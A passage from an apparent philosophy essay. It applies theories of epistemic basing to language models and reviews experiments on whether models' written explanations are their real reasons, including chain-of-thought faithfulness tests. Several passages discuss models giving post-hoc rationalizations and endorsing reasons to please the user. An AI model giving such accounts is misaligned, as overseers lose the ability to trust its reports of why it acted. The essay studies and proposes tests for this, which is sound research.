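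Even then, philosophers might disagree about whether to call each of two sufficient causes "the cause". Hitchcock (2003), in *Of humean bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation to analyse, and thinks philosophers should instead describe the many ways events can be connected. But the two networks work differently, whatever we decide to call a cause.

### Causal priority in case B

In case B the model answers "not prime" because of the user's remark, and then writes the factorization because it has given that answer. The written factorization is a pseudo-overdeterminant of the answer only if it meets clause 2(b). This clause requires that if the remark had been absent but the answer and the factorization had both still occurred, the factorization would have caused the answer and been causally prior to it.

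Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, suggests evaluating claims about what would have happened by going back to a time when the supposition still had a reasonable probability of coming true, and considering how probable the outcome is given the supposition. We can do this with a model by returning to the start of the conversation, leaving out the remark and running the model many times. On the invented numbers, it would answer "not prime" in about 40% of the runs, and in some of those it would go on to write the factorization. These runs contain the answer and the factorization without the remark, as clause 2(b) requires. But in all of them the factorization comes after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. We could put the factorization first, but that would be a different conversation, and a much bigger change than leaving out a remark.

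So the written factorization isn't a basis of the first answer, even on Swain's generous definition. The lawyer's case doesn't have this problem, even though in Kvanvig's version the cards also prompted him to look at the evidence again. His belief continues after he finds the reasoning, so the reasoning can be causally prior to his belief the next day.

Similarly, the factorization can be causally prior to the second answer, which the model gives after the user asks "Are you sure?" The remark and the first answer may both be causes of the second answer, so we have to imagine both gone. If the factorization would then have led to the same answer, as the 0.93 in the table suggests, Swain counts it as a basis of the second answer, whether it actually contributed or was only a backup. Causal theorists would still have to look inside the network to find out which it was.

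One could defend the first answer by appealing to an internal state instead of the text. If the network already represented 7 × 13 when it answered, but the remark kept that state from having any effect, the state could be causally prior to the answer and might meet Swain's definition. But the network must actually have been in that state. If the model merely could have worked out the factorization, its reason is like the newspaper story that the lawyer would have read but didn't. Swain's definition therefore doesn't support the idea that being able to produce a reason is as good as having it.

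## The view that judging a reason good makes it a basis

Swain tried to vindicate Lehrer's lawyer by asking what would have caused his belief. A doxastic theory of basing is a simpler way to reach the same verdict, because it leaves out causes. On this theory, a belief is based on a reason if the person has an appropriate meta-belief, which is a belief that the reason is a good one for the first belief. The lawyer sees that his complicated reasoning shows his client to be innocent, and on this theory that is enough to make the reasoning a basis of his belief, whatever the tarot cards contributed.

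The theory has some appeal apart from the lawyer example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that basing a belief on a reason involves taking proper account of the reason as evidence. Thinking carefully about a reason and accepting it seems like an excellent way to do that. It would be odd if this made no difference to whether someone believed for that reason.

### Tolliver's three conditions

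Joseph Tolliver, who devised the pendulum case against Swain, gave a doxastic definition in 1982. On his account, S bases her belief that b on a reason r at time t if and only if

1. at t, S believes b and believes r,
2. at t, S believes that the truth of r is evidence for the truth of b, and
3. where h is S's estimate at t of how likely b is, if S had come to believe r for the first time at t, she would have become more confident that the likelihood of b is at least h.

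The last condition handles the pendulum case. The student calculated the period from the length and knows that each is evidence for the other. The first two conditions alone would imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, which is backwards. Suppose she now thinks it 95% likely that the period is P. If she had only just learned the length, she would have become more confident that the probability was at least 95%. Tolliver claims that learning the period would not have made her more confident about the length in the same way, because she needed the length to calculate the period.

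That depends on how she would have learned the period. If she had timed the swing with a stopwatch, the result would have made her more confident about the length. Tolliver has to assume that she would still have calculated the period from the length, as she actually did. On that assumption, how she reached her belief determines the direction of basing, and a doxastic theory was supposed to explain basing without appealing to that.

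The condition may also give the wrong result for the lawyer, whom Tolliver wanted to count as basing his belief on the reasoning. If his absolute faith in the cards makes him completely certain that his client is innocent, and that he is right to be certain, the reasoning can't make him more confident. To get the result he wanted, Tolliver would have to suppose that the lawyer's faith leaves a little room for doubt.

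The case of Miss Not, who believes Mansour is guilty because of his looks, is a more basic problem. When she cites the fingerprints to the journalist, she sincerely believes that they are evidence of his guilt. If learning about them would have raised her confidence, she meets all three of Tolliver's conditions. On his theory, her belief is then based on the fingerprints, even though she would keep it if they turned out to be someone else's. Tolliver could accept this, but then his theory would no longer distinguish her from Miss Knowit, and drawing that distinction is the main reason for having a notion of basing.

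### Making a reason one's own by standing by it

In his papers, Leite defends a more demanding view of basing than Tolliver's, though the two views are often grouped together. Ye, for instance, cites Leite as holding that a meta-belief is sufficient for basing.

Leite argues against what he calls the Spectatorial Conception, on which the facts about a person's reasons are already settled when someone asks for them, and her answer is a report that may be right or wrong. He points out that it would be strange to answer, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these." We would usually tell such a person to make up her mind, not to investigate her psychology. Leite compares giving one's reasons to declaring an intention. Someone who sincerely declares that she intends to go home normally thereby intends it. Similarly, he thinks, someone who weighs the evidence and sincerely declares that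 she believes a claim for certain reasons normally thereby makes them her reasons.

He also argues that the Spectatorial Conception allows an incoherent pair of claims. If a person could discover the basis of her belief as she might discover someone else's, she could say, "My belief is based on this, but I don't base it on this, because it is a terrible reason." A causal theorist can reply that the first half describes what currently sustains the belief and the second half expresses a resolution to change it. People do say things like this about their prejudices, usually with some embarrassment.

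"Normally" matters in Leite's account. He proposes that a person believes p on the basis of q just when

- she believes q, endorses it as an adequate reason for p, and is committed to responding appropriately if it proves inadequate, for example by giving up p or looking for better reasons, and
- these endorsements and commitments play appropriate roles in a commonsense psychological explanation of her belief, thinking and conduct.

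The requirement that a reason explain the belief excludes rationalizers. A rationalizer may sincerely offer a reason, and even rehearse it in private, but it is not her reason because it does not explain why she believes what she does. Miss Not's remark to the journalist therefore does not change the basis of her belief.

The later paper, Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, makes the same exception. Leite holds that sincerely defending a belief with an argument establishes the argument's premises as one's reasons, "cases of irrationality aside". Most of the paper is about whether a judgement of support is necessary. Leite imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons to think that a lawn has moles, he replies that he has no idea. His first answer is then hard to take as a serious defence of his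 belief. This is evidence that offering a reason commits a person to its being a good one, but not that thinking a reason good makes it a basis.

Leite is therefore closer to the causal theorists than his attack on them suggests. They can agree that a sincere declaration often changes what sustains a belief, as Miss Not's review of her notes did. They disagree with him about whether, in a rational person, the declaration directly determines what the belief is based on or only tends to change what sustains it.

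### A judgement that is required but not enough

Robert Audi and Helen Longino also require a meta-belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they think the reason must cause the belief as well. (Korcz had earlier listed Longino with Tolliver, among those who treat the meta-belief as sufficient.) Audi's 1986 account is the more detailed. For him, S believes p for a reason r if and only if

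1. S believes both p and r,
2. S has a connecting belief that r supports p, for example by implying or indicating it,
3. the belief that r and the connecting belief together fully explain why S believes p,
4. S is disposed to attribute her belief in p to them without having to search for her reasons,
5. they do not produce or sustain her belief by accident, and
6. they do not do so through an "alien intermediary", such as a spilled cup of tea.

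The connecting belief is meant to distinguish a belief guided by a reason from one merely caused by it. A driver who notices her brakes squeaking may conclude that they are worn. She won't conclude that she is being a nuisance unless she also thinks that squeaky brakes make a driver a nuisance. Audi explains the difference by what the driver takes the squeaking to support.

Korcz doubts that we need connecting beliefs to explain this. Perceptual states also lead to some beliefs and not others, and Audi agrees that they can do so without any connecting belief. Korcz thinks that what a belief leads to depends on its content and on the person's other beliefs. He also describes being carried away by a clever Pepsi commercial into believing that Pepsi is good. He would find the idea that clever advertisements mean good soda ridiculous if it ever occurred to him. Until then, he would cheerfully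 mention the advertisements when asked why he thinks Pepsi is good. They seem to be his reason, though he has never judged them to be a good one.

### Children, hidden reasons and Ezekiel

The Pepsi case is one of several problems for the claim that basing requires a meta-belief. A small child who hears barking seems to believe there is a dog outside because of the barking, but she may have no concept of evidence. Audi replies that a connecting belief need not use such concepts, because the child can take the barking to be such that, if it is there, a dog is too. Others would require only a direct awareness of support, as in Moser's definition. Leite accepts that toddlers and most animals can't meet his requirement, but argues that adults have abilities that make them answerable for their beliefs in a way that toddlers are not. That is a reasonable claim about responsibility, but the child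 still seems to have a reason for her belief.

People can also be wrong about their reasons. Korcz imagines Wiley, who has studied so many pictures of roadrunners that his head is full of them. In the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He believes he saw a roadrunner because he knows that a small blur there is probably one, but he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly. If asked for his reason, he would cite the clear view, not what he knows about blurs.

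Leite could treat Wiley's confusion as a special circumstance, like amnesia or repression, that stops Wiley from acknowledging a reason he has. If no such circumstance explains the failure, Leite denies that the person had the reason. His example is someone who sees where a ball will land. A psychologist might explain her belief by sophisticated internal representations of motion, but it would be absurd to say that she was committed to their contents as her reasons.

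The case of Ezekiel is a counterexample to the opposite claim, that a meta-belief is enough for basing. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. When Exidor announces that believing in God gives Ezekiel a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel believes that too. It doesn't follow that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God. If he believes he saw an armadillo this morning, for instance, he presumably believes it because he saw one.

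Mittag points out that a doxastic theorist can avoid this result, because Ezekiel's meta-belief is about "everything else I believe" and doesn't mention the armadillo. But Mittag adds that if it had, the theorist should accept, other things equal, that the belief about the armadillo was based on the belief in God. We can therefore change the case so that Exidor goes through Ezekiel's beliefs one at a time. When Exidor reaches the armadillo, Ezekiel acquires the meta-belief the theory requires, but his belief that he saw an armadillo is still not based on his belief in God.

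### Korcz's two routes

Korcz's own theory, from 2000, allows a reason to become the basis of a belief either by causing the belief or through a meta-belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a subject S must believe that p and have the reason r at time t, and must also meet the conditions of at least one of these two routes.

On the causal route, a reason r is a basis for S's belief that p if r helps to cause or sustain the belief "internally", through a chain made up only of S's beliefs, other reasons and inferences, and S has not rejected r. S rejects r if she believes that it is no longer a good reason for p and has no meta-belief to the contrary.

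On the reflective route, S's belief that p is based on r when four conditions hold. First, S has a meta-belief, or a direct awareness, that r is a good reason to believe p. Second, the causal explanation of this meta-belief involves both r and S's belief that p. Third, r, the belief that p and any other reasons behind the meta-belief meet the conditions of the causal route with respect to the meta-belief, meaning that they cause it internally and S has not rejected them. Fourth, S has no contrary meta-belief.

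Lehrer's lawyer qualifies by the reflective route, because his belief that his reasoning is good comes from going through it and comparing it with what he believes about his client. Ezekiel does not qualify, because his meta-belief comes from Exidor's announcement and not from his belief in God together with his belief about the armadillo.

A more thoughtful Ezekiel might still be a counterexample to Korcz's conditions. Suppose he reasons, "Exidor says that my belief in God supports whatever else I believe. I do believe in God, and I believe that I saw an armadillo. So my belief in God supports my belief that I saw an armadillo." Both beliefs help to explain his meta-belief, through a chain that seems entirely internal, and he rejects neither. Korcz could also require the meta-belief to come from considering what the two beliefs are about, not merely from noticing that one has them. That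 seems to be the right idea, but it is not among his conditions.

The most common complaint about a theory with two routes to basing is that it is ad hoc. If basing is one relation, we would expect a single account of it, and a theory that offers two alternatives may simply list the cases its author wants to include. Korcz recognized this problem in his 1997 survey, which ends by calling for an account that is not "utterly ad hoc". The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that both routes are ways of taking account of evidence, since people sometimes respond to it directly and sometimes step back and evaluate it.

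This shows what the routes have in common, but not that both lead to basing. The lawyer took account of the evidence in forming an opinion about it, but Lehrer's critics deny that he did so in believing that his client is innocent.

Mittag grants that a lawyer who accepts his reasoning may seem better justified than one who dismisses it, but argues that a difference in propositional justification could explain this without any difference in basing. He also finds a fallacy in an argument for the non-causal route, which is roughly this. Someone can show that a reason justifies her belief and be justified on the basis of that reason. Someone can also show this when the reason has no causal connection to her belief. So someone can be justified on the basis of a reason that has no causal connection to her belief. This is like arguing that since a person can be in bed and awake, and can be in bed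 and asleep, she can be awake and asleep at once. Without that argument, the reflective route depends mostly on intuitions about the lawyer, which are not strong enough to support it.

### What a model's meta-belief could be

If a doxastic theory were true, a model's explanation could fairly easily give the basis of its answer, even if the explanation came after the answer and caused nothing. The model would only have to judge that the stated reason is good, though several things might count as making that judgment.

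A sentence of endorsement, such as "91 = 7 × 13, which shows that 91 is not prime," does not establish that the model judges the reason good, though it is the most obvious candidate for such a judgment. If the user asks for a reason, the model may produce the sentence because the request calls for one. Its endorsement would then resemble Ezekiel's, with the user in Exidor's place.

A better candidate is a judgement of support that stays the same when we reword the question, since the working sense of "belief" requires some stability. But stability isn't enough. However we phrase the question, Ezekiel will tell us that his belief in God is a good reason to think he saw an armadillo, and a model that approves of every reason we show it would be just as consistent. We also need to know whether the model can tell good reasons from bad ones.

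Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *From Evidence to Belief*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of supporting text and had the models state their confidence in their answers. For a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the supporting text was the working. The table gives average stated confidence and the share of correct answers, both in per cent.

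| Working supplied | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 7.8 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| Correct | 99.8 | 95.1 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| Faulty, but with the right final answer | 98.8 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 54.0 |
| Altered to conflict with the correct working | 93.1 | 2.3 | 88.3 | 16.5 |
| Taken from another problem | 76.5 | 6.6 | 89.0 | 19.5 |

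GPT-3.5's stated confidence was almost as high after faulty working as after correct working. It was higher with faulty working than with none, even though nearly all the answers given after faulty working were wrong. GPT-3.5 ignored working from another problem, so it could distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text, but apparently not a good argument from a bad one. GPT-4o's confidence was lower with faulty working than with none, but this is only weak evidence that it was more discriminating, because Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence of this kind across both models and all three sets of questions.

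A model's confidence in an answer is also only a rough guide to how the model rates the argument for that answer. A model might detect a fault in the working and still be confident because it has solved the problem another way. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may judge arguments much better.

Kim and colleagues varied the evidence, but to test for Ezekiel's problem we should also vary what the listener wants to hear. We could ask a model to rate two reasons for thinking that 91 is not prime, a good one (91 = 7 × 13) and a bad one (91 ends in 1). The user would be convinced that 91 is not prime in some conversations and that it is prime in others, and would object to each rating without giving an argument. We could then reverse the conclusion and ask how well the fact that 91 ends in 1 supports the claim that 91 is prime. Ratings that depend on the quality of the reason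 should stay the same in all these conditions. If the bad reason scores well whenever it favours the user's side, the model is endorsing reasons as Ezekiel does. The bad reason is the more informative test, because almost any model will approve of a correct factorization, whether it has judged the reason or is merely being agreeable.

The most demanding candidate is an internal state that tracks whether a reason supports an answer. Researchers could look for activations that differ between good and bad reasons regardless of what the user prefers, then alter them to see whether the model's ratings change. A model could have such a state without knowing anything about itself. Leite notes that a belief that one thing supports another usually isn't about anyone's beliefs. For example, the judgement that 7 × 13 = 91 shows that 91 isn't prime is about numbers, so a model could make it reliably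 even if it were very bad at reporting its own states. But for the same reason, we can't infer anything from the judgement about what produced the model's answer.

### Case B on the doxastic theories

Once the model in case B has followed the user's remark and written the factorization, Tolliver's conditions are easy to meet. The model is disposed to say that 91 is not prime, that 91 = 7 × 13, and that the second is evidence for the first. The condition about likelihood probably holds too, unless the user's remark has already made the model fully confident. Its continuing belief that 91 is not prime would then be based on the factorization, even if it would keep that belief after learning that the factorization was wrong.

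The first answer is harder to classify. The model may already have had 7 × 13 = 91 stored in its weights and been disposed to agree that a number with such factors isn't prime. If these dispositions count as beliefs, then on Tolliver's theory the factorization could be a basis of the first answer, although nothing representing it was active when the model answered. None of the causal or counterfactual theories gives this result.

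We should resist it. A woman might believe that 91 is not prime because a friend told her, know her multiplication tables, and know what a prime number is, without ever having put these together. She is ready to form the belief that 7 × 13 = 91 supports what her friend said, but she hasn't formed it yet. This distinction is hard to draw for a model, because asking it whether the factorization supports the answer may lead it to make the connection, so its reply is poor evidence that it had made the connection before we asked.

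Korcz's theory more clearly rules out the first answer's being based on the factorization. The factorization did not cause that answer, so the answer is not based on it by the causal route. The reflective route requires a meta-belief that already exists at the time and that the factorization helped to cause, but in case B the factorization had not yet had any effect.

After the explanation, whether the factorization is a basis depends on why the model endorses it. If the model endorses it because of what the factorization and the answer mean, 7 × 13 can be a basis of its continuing belief by the reflective route, without sustaining that belief. If the model endorses it only because the user asked for a reason, the factorization can't become a basis this way, as in Ezekiel's case. We can test this by leaving the answer in place, changing the factorization to "91 = 7 × 14" or to a true statement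 about some other number, and asking the model whether the new statement supports the answer. If the model still answers yes, its endorsement did not come from the reason. So even the part of Korcz's theory that lets a reason be a basis without causing the belief requires a causal experiment, which measures effects on the model's endorsement rather than on its answer.

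## The view that model answers are not based on reasons at all

So far we have assumed that a model has something like a belief, which a reason might support. Some philosophers deny this, and if they are right, a model has nothing that could be based on a reason. Others deny that models make inferences. On their view, even a model that believed that 91 = 7 × 13 could not infer from this that 91 is not prime, as a person does. Other sceptics make the empirical claim that the answers and actions of present models are not connected to the explanations that come with them.

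These denials need separate arguments. A model could have beliefs and make inferences and still give explanations that its answers don't depend on, as in case B. Conversely, a spreadsheet has no beliefs, but the total at the bottom of a column depends on the numbers above it. So someone who thinks models have no beliefs can still ask whether the answer depends on the written factorization.

Some basing doesn't involve inference, so denying that models make inferences doesn't rule out all basing. For example, Plantinga's belief that his leg hurts is based on the pain, but he doesn't infer it from anything. However, it is hard to see how a factorization could support the answer "not prime" except through an inference.

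### Whether there is a belief to support

Researchers have had trouble finding beliefs inside models. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They had probably picked up something superficial, such as whether a sentence is simple, positive and likely to appear on Wikipedia. This is a good reason to distrust the probes, but a model might have beliefs they missed.

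Other writers require much less. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. On one of them, a model knows something if it is true, the model has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, and the model can supply a rationale, even an ad hoc one. The factorization that the model in case B produced after answering would then count as a rationale, and the model would know that 91 is not prime. But Miss Not can also supply a rationale for her verdict, so this definition leaves out the basing relation.

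### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker at all. Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

In this sense, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises.

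The argument for the second premise is that a model's evidence would consist of facts about words, so it would be confusing words with things if it concluded that 91 is not prime because "not prime" often follows "91 is". But if most texts that mention 91 describe it as not prime, that is decent evidence that it isn't, at least for someone who thinks the texts are reliable. The premise also assumes that a network trained to predict words can represent only words. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general mistake of treating what a system was trained to do as a complete description of what it does.

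Stoljar and Zhang support the first premise by saying that if a supposed thinker never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it wasn't a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational thinker makes incorrect inferences, and an incorrect inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

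This reply is too quick, because the student presumably gets many other things right. Perhaps we can recognize mistakes as bad inferences only in someone who usually reasons well. Gottlieb and colleagues give a better reply when they appeal to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, on which an inference follows a rule built into the mind's architecture. The rule need not be a good one. A mind could have a built-in rule that leads from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained". Even a mind with only bad rules like this one would still be reasoning on this account.

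The second premise also matters less for basing than for thinking. If models did draw conclusions about numbers from irrelevant facts about words, their answers would be as badly based as Bobby's fortune-cookie belief, but they would still have a basis.

### Association and the ways to change it

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, models probably think only by association rather than by reasoning, if they think at all. In an associative transition, one thought brings up another because of a stored link between them, as the thought of Paris may bring up the thought of France. The link has no content of its own, so it isn't a reason for anything.

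Their test for association is based on what can change a transition. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits, and afterwards the smell makes her feel sick. It will still do so if she learns that the fish had been poisoned and that lutefisk as such wasn't to blame. Extinction, in which she repeatedly meets the smell without the sickness, can weaken the link. So can counterconditioning, in which something with the opposite value, pleasant or unpleasant, comes to accompany the smell. According to the test, a transition is probably associative if we can change it directly only in these two ways and not by rational intervention.

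Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does.

| Method | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" gets further training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep" | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
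| Changing a setting | A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random | Not a direct change to the transition |
| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational intervention |

If a model says that 91 is prime and a user points out that 7 × 13 = 91, the model may well withdraw its claim. Surprisingly, Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the model can't be acting on the user's reason. They grant that the user has supplied a reason, and that models can learn from examples in a prompt in a way that doesn't look much like association. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, for instance, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. But they argue that one has to believe a reason to act on it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

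The weak step is the claim that a model's beliefs must be in its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model's activations could carry one. If we show a man with severe amnesia who thinks 91 is prime that 7 × 13 = 91, he changes his mind for a good reason, even though he will forget it within the hour. A model that has the factorization in its context for the length of a conversation is in a similar position.

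They could reply that the user has only given the model a new input. In a fresh conversation, it would call 91 prime again, so the old transition is intact. This is true, but it is also true of the man with amnesia. The lutefisk example was supposed to show that an association resists evidence even while the person has the evidence in mind, since the smell makes her feel sick while she is thinking about the poison. If the model stops calling 91 prime while the factorization is in its context, its answer doesn't resist evidence in this way.

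However, the model may simply be giving way to an objection. To check, we could compare its response to "91 = 7 × 13" with its response to an equally confident "91 = 9 × 11", which is false. We should also use large numbers that are unlikely to appear in the training data, so the model can't rely on a stored link between a particular factorization and "not prime".

An experiment could also test the verdict on further training. Suppose a model wrongly calls two large numbers prime. We train it on many sentences that give the factors of one number, and on equally many that only mention the other. None of the sentences mentions primes. Extinction should weaken the link to "prime" equally in both cases, because both numbers appear without the word. If the model corrects itself only about the number whose factors it was given, extinction can't be the explanation. Researchers already propose a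 related check for edited models. Fierro and colleagues explain that if we change the football team a model gives for Lionel Messi, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in.

### A mathematical description of the sceptical view

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what models do, because a model is a Markov kernel. This is a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over the next token, κ(· | x). Højer then defines two properties that a model would need in order to behave as if it reasoned:

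- If t is a rewording that preserves the logic of the context, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) is at most some small number ε.
- If y follows from x by a logical rule, then κ(y | x) is at least 1 − δ, for some small number δ, and this remains so when we reword x.

Nothing in training forces ε or δ to be zero. A model is trained to match the statistics of its data, and Højer concludes that any consistency the model shows reflects regularities in those data rather than logic.

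But a kernel specifies only how likely each output is given each input, not how the model computes them. Two networks can have the same kernel, like the two that gave the same table of probabilities, and differ in whether a factorization contributes to the answer. So the fact that a model is a Markov kernel doesn't show that its answers have no basis. Højer's two properties are still useful because they define precisely what it would mean for a model to respond consistently to the logic of a text.

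### A correct diagnosis and a failed remedy

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori offers experimental evidence that model outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations". The main model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. In each round, the model received measurements of a system's performance, stated a hypothesis about the cause of the problem, chose a change to the system and got the results.

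| | Speeding up compiled programs | Tuning a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 10 benchmark programs | 1 small image classifier |
| Rounds | 10 per program, with 20 repetitions per configuration | 10, each with 10 passes through the training data |
| Available changes | 12 | 24 |
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Correct explanations | 41% | 90% |
| Difference | +31 points | −30 points |

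An action succeeded if it improved performance. An explanation was correct if the measurements changed as the hypothesis predicted. With the compiled programs, the model often improved performance while misidentifying the cause. On one benchmark it proposed reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. With the neural network, the model often identified the problem but failed to fix it. In one round it correctly blamed a change in training method for instability in the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the network. It then limited the size of the gradients, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

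Chacón Sartori infers that the model's explanations were not its reasons for acting, but neither half of the results supports this. A doctor might correctly diagnose a bacterial infection and prescribe an antibiotic because of her diagnosis, only for the treatment to fail because the bacteria are resistant. Similarly, limiting the gradients is a natural thing to try for someone who thinks they are unstable, so the failed action may well have been based on the diagnosis. An action based on a false belief can also succeed, so in the other half of the results, the model may have chosen its change because of its false hypothesis about cache misses.

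We can't tell from the difference between the two percentages how often a successful action followed a correct explanation. If 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of explanations were correct in the same set of rounds, then both were right in at least 50% of the rounds, and possibly in all of the 60% where the action succeeded. With the compiled programs, both could have been right in anywhere from 13% to 41% of rounds.

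Chacón Sartori adds that showing the model more of its earlier results didn't reliably help, though it should have if the model were basing its choices on accumulated evidence. When the history grew from five rounds to ten, the success rate fell from 50% to zero on one benchmark and rose from zero to 40% on another. This suggests that the model used its history badly, but unless the changes were noise, the history was affecting what it did.

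The data have other limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. A measurement can change as predicted by coincidence, and a correct explanation can concern something that nobody measured, so the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points. The paper emphasizes that causes are easier to observe in one task than in the other, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. The paper doesn't state how many times the tuning experiment was repeated, and the 60% and 90% are consistent with a single run of ten rounds. An appendix reports average success rates for the compiled programs of only 33.3% and 20.0% with the two lengths of history, and the paper doesn't reconcile these with the 72%.

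A small addition to the experiment would test basing directly. After the model writes that the gradients are unstable, we could replace that diagnosis with the hypothesis that the network is memorizing its training data, and leave the measurements unchanged. If the model then chooses a remedy for memorization, its choice depends on the stated diagnosis. If it still limits the gradients, the choice probably came from the measurements or from habit.

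### Internal steps that work like premises

Other researchers have run interventions of this kind inside networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use those researchers' results to argue that models have internal structures that perform some of the functions of human understanding. For instance, a pattern of activation for the Golden Gate Bridge can trigger one for San Francisco, because the weights between them store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

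Showing that such a pattern affects what the model writes isn't enough, because a premise should affect only the conclusions it bears on, and in the way its content requires. When Anthropic artificially strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought up the bridge even when asked which McDonald's food has the most calories.

A network called Othello-GPT comes closer. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece's colour, the network's prediction changed to a move that was legal on the altered board. The activations therefore influenced the move through what they represented about the board. But later work suggests that the network keeps track of the board with many local rules, some of which conflict.

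Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The model answered Austin when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento. The model had not written "Texas", so this resembles case D.

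Gottlieb and colleagues could say that this is only a chain of associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But a person may also recall these facts by association, and we would still say she thinks the capital is Austin partly because she thinks Dallas is in Texas. On the causal view, the answer is based on the intermediate state if that state contributes to it as a reason, and the change to Sacramento is good evidence that it does.

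The best evidence against pure association comes from a task where particular associations don't help. Millière and Buckner describe work by Wu and colleagues on a network that learned to follow chains of assignments in short computer programs. If a program sets *a* equal to *b*, *b* equal to *c* and *c* equal to 7, the network has to work out that *a* is 7. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but later developed a procedure that worked whatever the variables and values were. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on its activations. The procedure resembles a rule of inference, though it is unclear whether the network's internal states have the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require.

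That network learned a formal task, and ordinary language models are messier. Evidence suggests that they have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that other parts of the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. So a model could be capable of an inference and still not use it to reach a particular answer. Even when researchers find an internal inference, the model's written explanation may not describe it, since a model can do a sum by one method and describe another.

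### Evidence that would count against each view

Anyone whose reason for denying that models have beliefs is that the probes failed should reconsider if a better method succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be detectable in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. These experiments can't settle the separate disagreement with philosophers who think that no machine could have beliefs, whatever we found inside it.

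If a rational intervention changes a transition, Gottlieb and colleagues should give up their view of that transition. But as they apply their test, nothing a user writes could count as a rational intervention while the weights stay fixed, which rules out the most obvious source of contrary evidence in advance. The training experiment with two large numbers avoids this problem because it changes the weights. Højer's view is harder to refute. On that view, even a model that met both conditions perfectly would show only that its kernel was stable, and the remaining dispute would be mostly about the word "reasoning".

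Chacón Sartori allows that future systems might connect their actions to their explanations. If a model's choices changed to match when its diagnosis was altered, that would show that some current systems already do.

Those who find inferences inside models should also say what evidence would change their minds. They should withdraw a claim about an intermediate step if replacing that step changes the answer no more than an arbitrary edit of the same size does. They should also be cautious if the answer changes but rarely becomes the one the new content requires, as happened when Brauer and colleagues swapped the stored data at filler positions.

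## Experiments on reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning is much easier to experiment on than a network's internal steps, which researchers must first find among its activations. Researchers can delete a line from a chain of thought, or change a number in it, and see whether the model still gives the same answer. If the answer changes accordingly, the result resembles case A, and if it stays the same, the result looks more like case C. Many results fit neither case neatly.

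### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Several recent experiments adapt methods from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it reason before answering, usually in three to six sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In another, they used a second model to put a mistake into one sentence, then had the first model continue reasoning from there.

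The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When a mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%. This looks like case A, because the changed number affected the answer through the calculation.

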